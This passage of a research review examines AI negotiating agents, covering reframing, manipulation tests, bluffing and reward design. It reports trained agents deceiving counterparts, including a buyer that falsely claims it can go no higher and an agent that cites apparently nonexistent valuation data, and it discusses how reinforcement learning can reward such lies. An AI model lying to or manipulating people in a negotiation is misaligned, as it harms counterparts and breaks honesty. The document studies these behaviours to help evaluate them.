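Pasquier and colleagues compared bargaining-only agents with agents that could also reframe. In simulations with a buyer and a seller, adding reframing benefited at least one side and harmed neither. This did not hold in more complex encounters, in which agents exchanged sets of resources. The researchers used simulations because they had not managed to derive the consequences of their model mathematically. An earlier paper by Rahwan, Pasquier and colleagues, *On the benefits of exploiting underlying goals in argument-based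 negotiation*, offers a formal framework for comparing the deals agents can reach by exchanging goals with those they can reach by exchanging offers alone.

The 2010 simulations are easier than the job offer partly because they assume that both agents know every goal, every resource and every way of reaching a goal from the start. The buyer knows that it is possible to fly to Sydney and is wrong only about the price. Reframing in this model therefore means tracing a position to a goal and correcting a belief. This lets the agents reach deals they would have missed by exchanging offers alone, but they never think of anything that was not already in their data, whereas the firm in the job offer came up with the fixed home days.

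Second, the two agents' plans in the model never require the same resource, and their goals never conflict, so the model doesn't cover the two research groups that both needed the microscope in the mornings. Many of the negotiations in which reframing would be most useful are of this kind, since parties often start negotiating because they need the same resource.

### PRISMA: training an agent to reframe feelings

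Language models can remove the first restriction. A model exposed to text about home working, day centres and video links can suggest them even if no developer has listed them as resources. This does not establish whether training makes it better at suggesting such options.

Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) come close to this subject in *PRISMA*, where they trained a language model to reframe as one step in responding to a user's emotions. They first had ChatGPT write 840 negotiations over job offers and 1,648 over camping supplies. In these dialogues, a fixed series of written steps precedes each of the agent's messages: naming the user's emotion, explaining its cause, looking at the situation from another angle, turning a "limiting belief" into a constructive one, and choosing one of 12 strategies. One strategy, positive framing, moves attention from possible losses to achievable gains,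 which changes the reference point. Another, problem solving, seeks solutions that meet both sides' needs.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, to imitate these texts and then refined it in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote several lines of reasoning for the same point in a conversation. A program measured how similar in meaning each resulting reply was to the one in the ChatGPT dialogue. It marked the reasoning as good if the similarity was above 0.8 and bad if below 0.4, and training made the good reasoning more likely.

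This signal does not reward a better deal. If the model proposed an option that ChatGPT had not, the new reply would probably resemble the reference less, and the program would leave it out or mark it as bad. The method can teach an agent to propose the kind of options that appear in the examples, but it does not reward the agent for proposing other kinds.

The tests have the same limitation. Most of the automatic scores measure text quality, emotion recognition and how well the reply fits the chosen strategy. Three evaluators also held 25 negotiations each with the systems and rated them from 1 to 5. In the job negotiations, PRISMA scored 4.36 for bargaining efficacy and 4.30 for fairness, compared with 4.18 and 4.12 for a model trained on the same preferences with reinforcement learning. Efficacy here includes the ability to present incentives that influence the counterpart, so a high rating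 could reflect a valuable offer or merely a persuasive one, and the study has no payoff tables to distinguish the two.

When Kajare and colleagues removed the reframing steps (the change of angle and the revision of beliefs) from the model's reasoning, the score for appropriate emotion in the job negotiations fell from 0.842 to 0.828, and the score for following the chosen strategy fell from 0.823 to 0.792. These steps appear to help the model write suitable replies, but their effect on the deals is unknown.

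The published conversations contain a possible example of an added option. A user who wanted a salary of 90,000 (the transcript gives no currency) objects to an offer of 60,000, and the agent proposes performance bonuses tied to promotion. The user says that this sounds better and eventually accepts. The agent never says how large the bonuses would be. They might close the whole gap or almost none of it, so the user accepted a better-sounding offer without knowing what it was worth.

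In a conversation about camping supplies, the user is uneasy about getting only one bundle of firewood. The agent offers to "reframe this positively" and says that one bundle is enough to stay warm. The user agrees to the unchanged allocation. Later the user, still worried about the cold, suggests swapping some water for more firewood, and the agent accepts. The allocation improved because the user still had the doubt that the agent had tried to remove. An evaluator who measured only the user's mood after the first reassurance would have recorded the reframing as a success.

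Kajare and colleagues acknowledge that measures such as similarity cannot replace results for users, and call for controlled studies. They also report that the agent sometimes prescribes a solution without asking about the user's constraints. It offered one user a fast promotion track in return for a fixed number of hours before finding out whether the user could work them. An agent that doesn't ask about constraints will have trouble finding options like the fixed home days.

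### ALSO: choosing when to look for new options

The instructions in *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) are closer to integrative bargaining. The system leaves the language model unchanged. Before each message, a small separate network chooses one of 12 strategy instructions and adds it to the model's description of its role. One instruction is to focus on interests and propose options that expand the pie. Another is to find the real issues beneath the stated positions, and a third describes logrolling. The list also includes instructions to apply time pressure and to feign little interest in valuable items, so the design favours the integrative ones only if they score well.

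The network reads the conversation so far and predicts a reward for every instruction. The system keeps a running score for each:

new score = 0.9 × old score + predicted reward

The agent then picks an instruction at random, favouring those with higher scores. An instruction whose score is 0.1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. After each turn, a language model judges how the conversation is going, and the network uses this judgement to improve its predictions. Because old scores count for less over time, the agent can change its approach when the counterpart does.

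Li and colleagues tested the system on Sotopia, a set of role-played social situations that includes negotiations, and on 14 of its harder scenarios. Both sides used the method in the main tests. GPT-4o rated the finished conversations.

| Rating on the hard scenarios | Range | No strategy | ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the agent's goal | 0 to 10 | 6.52 | 7.11 |
| Relationship between the parties | −5 to 5 | 1.32 | 2.43 |
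| New information gained | 0 to 10 | 4.37 | 5.47 |

The higher score for information is consistent with the agents asking each other more about their situations, though the judge did not record whether they learned about goals. The rating for achieving their own goals rose by about 0.6 points out of 10. This gain might come from new options, better trades or one side giving in sooner, and the rating does not distinguish between them. On the full set of scenarios, the goal rating was nearly the same as the best competing method's (8.50 against 8.51).

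An example in the paper shows how hard it is to tell an integrative solution from a compromise. A homeowner wants her cousin's partner to move out, and the partner wants to stay. Without strategies, they repeat their positions until time runs out. With ALSO, they agree that the partner can stay a couple more weeks, and the judge's score is high. The agreement ended a deadlock, but a later move-out date is still a point between the two original demands. Follett would probably have called it a compromise. An integrative solution might have started from why the homeowner wanted the partner gone or where else the partner could live.

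The integrative instructions did not stand out either. Across all scenarios, the two strategies with the highest average reward were an appeal to rational calculation and an instruction to treat disagreement as productive. Both averaged 4.00, compared with 3.79 without a strategy. The system did come to favour the integrative instruction in one of four conversations that the paper traces in detail, a joint problem-solving task. This suggests that an agent can learn when a judge will rate such an approach highly, but it doesn't show whether the approach gave the parties anything new to agree on.

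### An experiment that would settle it

PRISMA trains reframing without scoring the deals, and ALSO selects integrative instructions without counting the options they produce. An experiment could address both gaps by giving the parties hidden goals, letting them write terms outside the preset list, and fixing the payoffs before the negotiation starts.

The job offer already contains most of what is needed. The researchers would give the candidate's agent private instructions that describe the parent and the two weekdays. The agent would have to open by demanding remote work and truthfully explain why if the firm asks. The contract would have a free-text field for the working arrangement. Before the first negotiation, the researchers would write down how any arrangement translates into points. For example, the points for the parent's care could depend on the share of Tuesdays and Thursdays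 that the candidate spends at home. After the talks, two people who do not know which agent took part would read the clause and record the days, and a script would convert them into points.

The best contract on the original menu in this design has a joint surplus of 50. Logrolling cannot exceed that, so any higher surplus must come from an option the parties added. The researchers would report how often this happens and check that neither side does worse than in the logroll. A deal that gives the firm 48 points and the candidate 31 would fail this check even if the candidate was happy to sign it.

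Two extra versions of the test would help show why the firm's agent misses the home days. The first would include the candidate's goal in the agent's instructions. If the agent then finds the home days, but misses them in the original test, it needs to learn to ask about the candidate's goal. The second would put the home days on the menu. If the agent picks them from the menu, but doesn't think of them when told only the goal, it can recognise a good option but can't yet invent one.

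Some scenarios should contain no better option. For example, a candidate may want remote work because they live in another city and cannot come to the office at all, so two home days a week are worth nothing to them. The firm's agent should find this out and settle for the logroll. Without such cases, training could teach the agent to offer two home days to everyone. For the same reason, the test should use goals that were absent from training, such as a medical treatment, a shared car or a second job.

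To isolate the effect of training, the researchers would compare three versions of the same model with identical instructions. One would have no negotiation training, one would be trained only on fixed menus, and one would be trained on scenarios with hidden goals and open terms. If the untrained model finds a better option in 20% of negotiations and the trained one in 40%, about 80 negotiations per version would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Each version's 80 negotiations should use different scenarios, because repeating the same conversation adds little evidence.

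The candidate's agent should also report its estimate of what each arrangement is worth to its principal, both before and after the talks. If the firm's agent has corrected a mistaken belief, the estimate will move towards the figure the script calculates. If the estimate rises above that figure, the firm's agent has made the deal look better than it is.

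## Where reframing ends and manipulation begins

When the firm's agent makes a deal look better than it is, it may have lied, chosen its facts selectively or made an honest mistake, and an evaluator has to decide which of these to penalise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report notes that researchers disagree about how to separate the two in practice.

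### Four tests on three sentences

Suppose the candidate has asked for remote work, and the firm's agent would rather not grant it. The agent might say any of the following.

| | What the agent says | What it knows | Deal the candidate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Our managers don't call people in on their fixed home days." | This is true, and the candidate had heard otherwise | Early start, two fixed home days: 48 points for the firm, 40 for the candidate |
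| Selective emphasis | "A hybrid week gives you more time at home than your other offer." | This is true, but the firm would also accept remote work in return for an early start | Early start, hybrid week: 45 and 20 |
| False claim | "People who start early usually get promoted within a year." | This is false | Early start, hybrid week: 45 and 20 |

The candidate's BATNA is worth 15 points. Four tests that an evaluator might use give different verdicts.

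| Test | Explanation | Selective emphasis | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence true and not misleading? | Yes | True, but possibly misleading | No |
| Would it still work if the agent disclosed its purpose? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Would the candidate endorse the deal when fully informed? | Yes | Depends on what "fully informed" includes | No |
| Is the candidate better off than at the BATNA, by their earlier values? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

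The BATNA test is the easiest to run because a script can do it, but it passes the deal reached through the lie. The selective emphasis and the false claim lead to the same contract, so no test of the contract alone can tell them apart. The BATNA test does catch worse cases. If the promise of promotion had led the candidate to accept an early start in the office, which was worth nothing to them, the deal would have failed the test.

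The truth test can identify the lie but is less reliable for the selective emphasis, because a true statement can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. The comparison with the other job leaves the candidate with a false belief if they conclude that remote work is impossible, but not if they take it as a sales pitch. In a staged negotiation, the evaluator can check for this by asking the candidate's agent, before and after the message, how likely it thinks the firm is to accept remote work.

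The disclosure test follows from definitions that treat manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's purpose determines whether its advice is exploitative. An agent that tells someone to stand up may be helping them if it does so because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploiting them if its main aim is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour.

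In a negotiation, however, the candidate already knows that the firm's agent wants good terms for the firm, so a definition based on hidden objectives, read literally, would not count the promotion claim as manipulation. The test works better if the agent has to disclose the purpose and method of the particular sentence. The candidate would probably keep asking for remote work if the agent said, "I am comparing this with your other offer so that you stop asking for remote work," and the promotion claim would lose its effect if the agent said, "I made up the part about promotion."

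The evaluator running the endorsement test has to decide which facts the candidate learns. If those facts include the other side's limit, hardly any bargain passes. A café that paid $900 for its coffee would want to pay less once it learned that the roaster would have taken $800. It makes more sense to include only facts that affect what the deal is worth to the party being tested. The selective emphasis then passes, because the candidate was right about what a hybrid week is worth. The false claim fails if an informed candidate would have kept asking for remote work. The evaluator should ask whether the candidate would have stopped negotiating at that point, since even an informed candidate would take 20 points over 15 if those were the only choices.

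### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues wanted an account of manipulation that applies even when an AI system's designers did not intend the system to manipulate anyone. They reviewed definitions from philosophy and computer science and found four recurring elements, each of which has problems.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can show this in a causal influence diagram, whose arrows connect the system's actions to their effects and to its reward. For the firm's agent, one path runs from its message to the candidate's estimate of the deal, then to acceptance and the firm's points. The honest explanation and the false claim both work through this path. A developer who finds the incentive therefore knows that training may produce manipulation, but cannot tell from the incentive alone whether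 a particular sentence is manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that doesn't require consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. This excludes accidents, such as a falsehood an agent produces while trying messages at random. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one approach they discuss is to check whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. An evaluator could rerun the job negotiation with a firm that prefers a late start. If the agent now claims that people who start late get promoted, its errors change with the firm's interests and are unlikely to be accidental.

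Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people notice and accept it, and coercion if they notice but do not accept it. Asking people what they noticed is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because they may misunderstand the system or tend to answer yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but that tying the two too closely can backfire. For instance, a candidate might recognise flattery and still give in to it.

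One definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. This can contradict the BATNA test. Suppose the candidate hears a false claim and signs a deal worth 5 points more than their BATNA. If they would have got the logroll without the claim, it left them 20 points worse off. If the talks would otherwise have failed, it left them 5 points better off. A developer can estimate the effect by returning to the same point in a staged negotiation, removing the claim, and running the rest many times.

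*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) holds that manipulation always causes "process harm", because it tries to get around a person's reasoning, but causes "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person. The paper contrasts this view with the EU's AI Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when these cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

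Researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group instead read information cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to a one-sided selection of facts.

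The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. Evaluators who only count manipulative sentences may therefore misjudge the harm, but they would miss failed attempts if they measured only harm.

### When the counterpart's values change

All four tests are harder to apply when the talks change what a party wants. Suppose the firm's agent talks a candidate into valuing visibility in the office above the parent's care. The candidate will then gladly agree to an early start in the office, which is worth 30 points by their new values and nothing by their old ones.

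Carroll, Foote and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, which assigns a value to every outcome. In their model, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions can change, partly because of what the AI system does, so the same outcome can have a different value afterwards.

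In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and his first exposure to them is worth −100 to him. That exposure also converts him, so every later one is worth +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time of the exposure, will convert him if it has at least three chances, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero he gets from being left alone. By his original values, the system should not expose him to conspiracy theories at all.

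Scoring everything by the final values is even worse, because it rewards the system for making people easier to please. Scoring by the initial values also fails, because it can lock people into views they would have outgrown, or make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his initial wish keeps encouraging him even after he becomes a poet and hates the life.

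Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards, and each could either encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious requires the system's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of values the person could come to hold. In a negotiation, the nearest thing to doing nothing is the BATNA. Suppose the candidate's other job is worth 15 points by either set of values, and each day in the office is worth 6 points after the change of mind.

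| Contract with an early start | By earlier values | By later values | Beats the BATNA by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0 | 30 | No |
| Remote | 40 | 0 | No |
| Two fixed home days | 40 | 18 | Yes |

Here the standard selects the same bridging solution that came from asking about the parent. But applied strictly, it would also rule out remote work for a candidate whose mind nobody had tried to change, just because an agent could have changed it. A less demanding test checks only the values the candidate actually held before and after the talks. An evaluator can credit the agent with deals that beat the BATNA by both sets of values, and report separately how often the counterpart's values shifted.

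In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that how people form preferences matters more than choosing one moment to measure them. They distinguish four layers of preference (immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values) and point out that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. They think a good process leads to coherent values that rest on sound knowledge and that people endorse on reflection. They also require a good process to limit manipulation, so using their criteria to define manipulation would be circular. The layers are still useful, because arguing that a day centre could look after the parent changes only a practical goal, whereas the speech about visibility attacks a long-term commitment.

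In 2023, Carroll and colleagues suggested asking people whether they approve of a change after it has happened. This helps less than it seems to, because the influence may have produced the approval. Their later paper describes an assistant that soothes a woman's worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up truly satisfied.

The problem is simpler when the counterpart is an AI agent. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) counts information, arguments and framings as persuasion if they lead the target agent to prefer the requested action. By that definition, the speech about visibility would count only as persuasion of the candidate's agent. But the candidate was not in the conversation and still has a parent to look after on Tuesdays and Thursdays. If only the agent's priorities have changed, the principal's original values are the obvious standard for judging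 the reframing.

### Withholding, bluffing and lying

If the firm asks what else the candidate has been offered, the candidate can withhold the answer. They can also bluff, which here means making a false statement about their own limit or intentions, such as claiming they would never accept less than full remote work when they would. Or they can lie about the world, for example by saying that the law forbids the firm to refuse. A bluff is also a lie, but it does different damage from a lie about the world.

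A bluff about the candidate's limit changes what the firm thinks it can get, but the firm still knows what each contract is worth to it, so the bluff cannot trick it into signing below its own BATNA. The claim about promotion can trick the candidate into doing so, because it changes what the candidate thinks a contract is worth. Bluffs can still prevent deals that would benefit both sides. If the café insists that it cannot pay more than $850 and the roaster insists that it cannot take less than $950, they lose a deal worth $200. Bluffing about priorities is especially bad for integrative bargaining. A candidate who pretends to care most about the start date may end up with a late start and office work, the trade that leaves both sides worse off than no deal.

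Albert Carr gave the classic defence of bluffing in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968). He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing. He argued that business has its own rules too, and that a bluff within them is not a moral failing because the other parties expect it.

The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers make a similar allowance. They forbid false statements of material fact to third parties, but the official commentary says that estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. "My client won't go below $900" would usually fall within this allowance for what is often called puffery. A false promotion rate is neither an estimate of price nor a statement of intention. These rules bind lawyers, so they show what one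 profession tolerates but do not settle what a company's software may say.

Carr's argument depends on everyone knowing the rules. A candidate who changes jobs once a decade may not know them, while the firm's agent may negotiate thousands of times a year. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and their definition makes no exception for prices. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models is also stricter than Carr. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests.

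An honest agent can withhold its principal's BATNA without deceiving anyone. It may win a smaller share against a skilled bluffer, although more frequent lying was associated with only a small gain in *PieArena*. If it becomes known for honesty, counterparts have reason to believe it when it says it cannot go any lower.

A game in which the buyer knows how often the seller bluffs makes Carr's defence more precise. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, describes an agent built for a competition in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. In the persuasion game, a seller knows whether a product is good and the buyer does not. Let p be the share of good products, v what a good one is worth to the buyer and u what a bad one is worth. The highest rate at which the seller can recommend bad products without losing a rational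 buyer is

bluff rate = p × (v − price) / ((1 − p) × (price − u))

Suppose one product in three is good, a good one is worth $150, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $100. The formula gives 25%, so out of 12 products, the seller recommends all 4 good ones and 2 of the 8 bad ones. The buyer pays $600 for these six products, which are worth $600 in total.

This strategy passes the disclosure test because the buyer knows the bluff rate and buys anyway. On average, the buyer does no worse than with their BATNA, which is to buy nothing. Yet a third of the recommendations are false, and an honest seller would have left the buyer with a gain of $200. Bluffing may be less deceptive when the buyer knows the rules, but it is still harmful. It also worked less well in practice than in the formula, because real opponents remembered past bluffs. A single exposed bluff could stop a buyer from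 purchasing for the rest of the game, which cost the seller more than the bluff had earned. Arnold's agent therefore did not bluff in the first three rounds and later stayed below the calculated rate.

### Fairness as a weapon

Arnold's agent is also a hard case for the four tests because of how it uses moral language. A conventional program calculates each offer, and a language model writes the accompanying message. The message can appeal to care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. The agent tries these appeals and increasingly favours those that have worked. If it can identify its opponents, it does this separately for each one.

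In one bargaining game over a fixed sum, the opponent called its proposal a fair split. The agent replied, "Calling a 70% share 'fair' undermines the integrity of this negotiation." It then described its own offer as honest and clean. Arnold calls this counter-framing, which means turning the opponent's moral vocabulary against the opponent's position.

The truth test is hard to apply here because whether a split is fair is partly a matter of opinion, and the agent may even have been right to object to 70%. The deal would also pass the BATNA test, since any share is better than nothing. The disclosure test is more useful, because the message would probably be weaker if the agent added, "I am talking about integrity because such words have worked on opponents like you." The program had already chosen the sum, so fairness played no part in the offer. If the agent would call any sum it proposed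 fair, the opponent learns nothing from the word. An evaluator could check this by having the agent play the other side of the same dispute and seeing whether its standard of fairness changes with its interests.

Other messages went further. One cited "industry valuation data" to argue for a price closer to cost, and another said that a "proven negotiation protocol" established the sum the agent wanted. Arnold mentions no such data or protocol. If they did not exist, these claims were false, and Carr's poker analogy applies to them less easily than to a bluff about one's limit. The agent's instructions stated that bluffing and rhetorical pressure were "explicitly legal" in the competition, but a principal who deployed the same agent with customers could not assume that the customers had agreed to those rules.

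How much the moral language achieved is uncertain.

| Game | Messages | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 9,337 | 30.9% (care) | 65.8% (loyalty) |
| Bargaining | 4,661 | 12.4% (authority) | 18.1% (loyalty) |
| Negotiation over price | 7,558 | 2.8% (authority) | 5.1% (purity) |

The large gap in the persuasion game is partly an artefact, because half of the messages about care honestly advised the buyer not to buy. Among actual sales pitches, the rates were 49.8% for care and 68.4% for loyalty. When the agent recommended a bad product, they were 59.6% and 73.5%. The differences in price negotiation were not statistically significant. This pattern suggests that moral language matters most when the other side cannot check what it is getting, which is also when such language can do the most damage. However, the agent chose its appeals based on earlier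 results, so the figures do not show that the words caused the sales. Arnold did not test whether counter-framing in particular improved outcomes.

### Engaging with a view without deferring to it

An agent can also take up a counterpart's words to understand them. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish receptiveness, which means engaging thoughtfully with a view one may not share, from deference, which means changing one's judgement to suit the other person. Suppose the firm says it needs someone in place when the project begins. A receptive agent for the candidate might reply, "I can see why the timing matters, and my client can start early. Remote work still matters most to them." A deferential agent would agree to office work because the firm sounded determined, and its principal would lose 40 points.

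Isley and colleagues studied moral advice rather than negotiation. They described the same conflict to language models from the user's perspective and from a neutral one, and checked whether the models blamed the user less in the user's version. On their scale, 0.5 means that the perspective made no difference on balance, and higher scores mean deference. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models formed a judgement before rewriting their answer in a more receptive style, they became much more receptive, but their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50.

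A negotiating agent could work the same way, by settling its offer before it writes the message, as Arnold's agent already does. Settling the offer first can stop a friendly style from turning into concessions, but it doesn't keep the message honest.

Evaluators can also mistake receptiveness for deference. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human advice in a more receptive style, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewrites scored higher on common measures of sycophancy. To avoid this error in a negotiation, an evaluator can have the counterpart repeat a demand more firmly without adding information, then check whether the agent's terms have changed.

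## Choosing the reward and the training partner

Before training, a developer chooses which outcomes to reward and whom the agent practises against. Both choices affect how the agent treats its counterpart. They also interact, because an agent trained with the same reward can learn to make trades or to be stubborn, depending on its practice partner.

### The training loop

Several recent studies train negotiating agents with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same negotiation. The developer picks a scenario, such as the job offer, and has the agent negotiate it a few times with the same counterpart. The attempts differ because a language model's output is partly random. A script then scores each result.

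Suppose the firm's agent makes four attempts and the reward is the firm's payoff. One attempt fails, which leaves the firm with its BATNA. The others end in the split, the logroll and the early start with two fixed home days. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, give the formula as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

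where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Here the mean is 32 and the standard deviation is 12.8.

| Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 15 | −1.33 |
| Split | 25 | −0.55 |
| Logroll | 40 | 0.62 |
| Early start, two fixed home days | 48 | 1.25 |

The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the agent's words more likely if they came from an attempt with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative. Larger advantages have more effect, up to a cap that keeps each adjustment small. The calculation leaves out the counterpart's words because the agent did not choose them. The loop then starts again with another scenario.

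*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses groups of eight attempts and argues that comparing attempts within one context gives a less noisy signal than using raw rewards. The paper also rewards well-formed messages, so that the agent has something to learn from early in training, when successful deals are still rare.

The loop can reinforce only what the agent tries. If no attempt includes the home days, the agent cannot learn to propose them, and if all the attempts end in the same deal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. All of an agent's words in a negotiation also share one advantage, so a useful question and a lie in the same successful attempt both become more likely. Over many attempts, the effect of useless remarks should cancel out, but a lie that wins points will continue to be reinforced. Anantaprayoon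 and colleagues acknowledge that a single score for the outcome makes it hard to credit particular moves.

### Three rewards on the same deals

The reward for the firm's agent could be the firm's own payoff, the sum of both sides' payoffs, or the Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains over their BATNAs of 15. The rewards for three honest deals are as follows.

| Deal | Firm, candidate | Own payoff | Joint payoff | Nash product |
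|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 25, 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Logroll | 40, 40 | 40 | 80 | 625 |
| Early start, two fixed home days | 48, 40 | 48 | 88 | 825 |

All three rewards rank the deals in the same order. They would also train the agent about equally strongly, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If these deals formed a group, the home-days deal would have an advantage of 1.08 with the own payoff, 0.94 with the joint payoff and 1.01 with the Nash product. The choice of reward starts to matter when a deal is lopsided.

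| Deal | Firm, candidate | Own payoff | Joint payoff | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, hybrid week | 45, 20 | 45 | 65 | 150 |
| Late start, two fixed home days | 8, 50 | 8 | 58 | −245 |

Rewarding the agent for its own payoff encourages it to demand the early start with a hybrid week instead of offering the logroll, even though the candidate loses 20 points and the firm gains 5. A firm might object if it wants the candidate to stay for years, or if the demand drives candidates away. Whether the agent learns to make the demand depends on its training partner, because the demand raises its expected reward only if the candidate is very likely to accept. The agent would learn to insist if its partner was accommodating, and to offer the logroll if its partner often walked away.

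The joint payoff encourages the agent to find the largest total, whoever gets it. It ranks the late start with home days above the split, even though that deal gives the firm only 8 points, less than its BATNA. Few principals would want an agent that gives away their points whenever the other side gains more than they lose.

The Nash product penalises deals that are lopsided in either direction and encourages trades that leave each side well above its BATNA. The firm could still object that it is paying for an agent that turns down 5 points for the firm to save the candidate from losing 20.

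A developer can also set the reward to the firm's payoff plus some fraction of the candidate's. With these numbers, the logroll scores higher than the early start with a hybrid week if the fraction is above 0.25, and the late start with home days scores lower than the split if the fraction is below 0.68. These limits depend on the payoff table, so a developer should check a few lopsided deals by hand before training.

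### A buyer trained on price

The fullest account of what an own-payoff reward teaches comes from a negotiation over price alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model with 30 billion adjustable numbers. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. They bargained over 802 products from Amazon listings, and the researchers kept another 128 for testing. The buyer knew its budget and the seller knew its cost. Each had up to six messages, and each message contained private reasoning, a remark to the other side and a formal action such as an offer. The software intercepted any seller offer below cost, so the buyer could not profit from such mistakes. The reward for a deal was

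reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

The buyer earns 1 if it pays exactly the seller's cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget. Ending without a deal also earns 0. When the cost is above the budget, any deal gives a negative reward, so the buyer should leave. Offering more than the budget or breaking the message format earns −1. Each training step used eight negotiations for each of 64 products, so the 60 steps took about 30,700 negotiations.

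The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases.

| Training steps | Buyer's opening offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall sharply from close to the budget | The reward rises |
| 12–20 | Reach a low point | Sellers refuse, talks drag on and the deal rate hits its minimum |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | The deal rate recovers |
| 30–60 | Fall again | The deal rate holds at about 90% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to "advanced persuasion", because low offers no longer caused deadlock and the talks grew longer. The evidence for this is thin, because they did not measure persuasion separately, and when they split the negotiations by type, the talks in which a deal was possible settled at a shorter length after the deadlock. The buyer may mainly have learned how far and how fast to raise its offers to this seller.

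Whatever the cause, the trained buyer became very good at getting low prices. The table shows how it and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, the strongest untrained model in the study, did against five sellers. The last three sellers use the same model as the training seller, but with instructions to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly everything.

| Seller | Trained buyer: reward, deal rate | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward, deal rate |
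|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.766, 92% | 0.402, 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408, 75% | 0.182, 91% |
| Begging | 0.695, 77% | 0.380, 89% |
| Insulting | 0.499, 73% | 0.227, 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.117, 40% | 0.026, 7% |

Two models more than 20 times its size, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1, earned 0.342 and 0.324 against the ordinary seller. Before training, the buyer earned 0.013 and broke its budget in about 10% of negotiations. Afterwards it almost never did. (For GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers, the paper's main text gives lower rewards, 0.126 and −0.001, than the appendix figures in the table. The trained buyer leads on either set.)

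The published transcripts show one cologne negotiation before and after training. The list price was $70, the buyer's budget $56 and the seller's cost $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then truthfully said that $56 was its maximum, and paid that. The trained buyer opened at $10, saying it was "really tight on budget", and moved to $25. When the seller asked for $35, the buyer noted in its private reasoning that this was still within budget. It then offered $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, citing the supposed limit in its own reasoning.

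The statement about the limit was therefore false, and it seems to have worked. The buyer earned a reward of 0.79 by paying $30, and would have earned 0.64 by paying the $35. The remark about a tight budget is harder to attribute to training, because the buyer's instructions included almost the same words in a sample answer. Both remarks concern the buyer's own position, not the product, so they are closer to bluffing than to the false promise of promotion in the job offer. One transcript cannot show how often the buyer bluffed, and Liu and colleagues neither counted false statements nor discouraged them through the reward.

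### What a price cannot teach

A price only divides the surplus, so the trained buyer could create value only by closing deals that suited both sides. Training did raise its deal rate with the ordinary seller from 73% to 92%. Within a deal, any extra money the buyer gained came from the seller. Asking about the seller's needs could help the buyer only by revealing the seller's limit.

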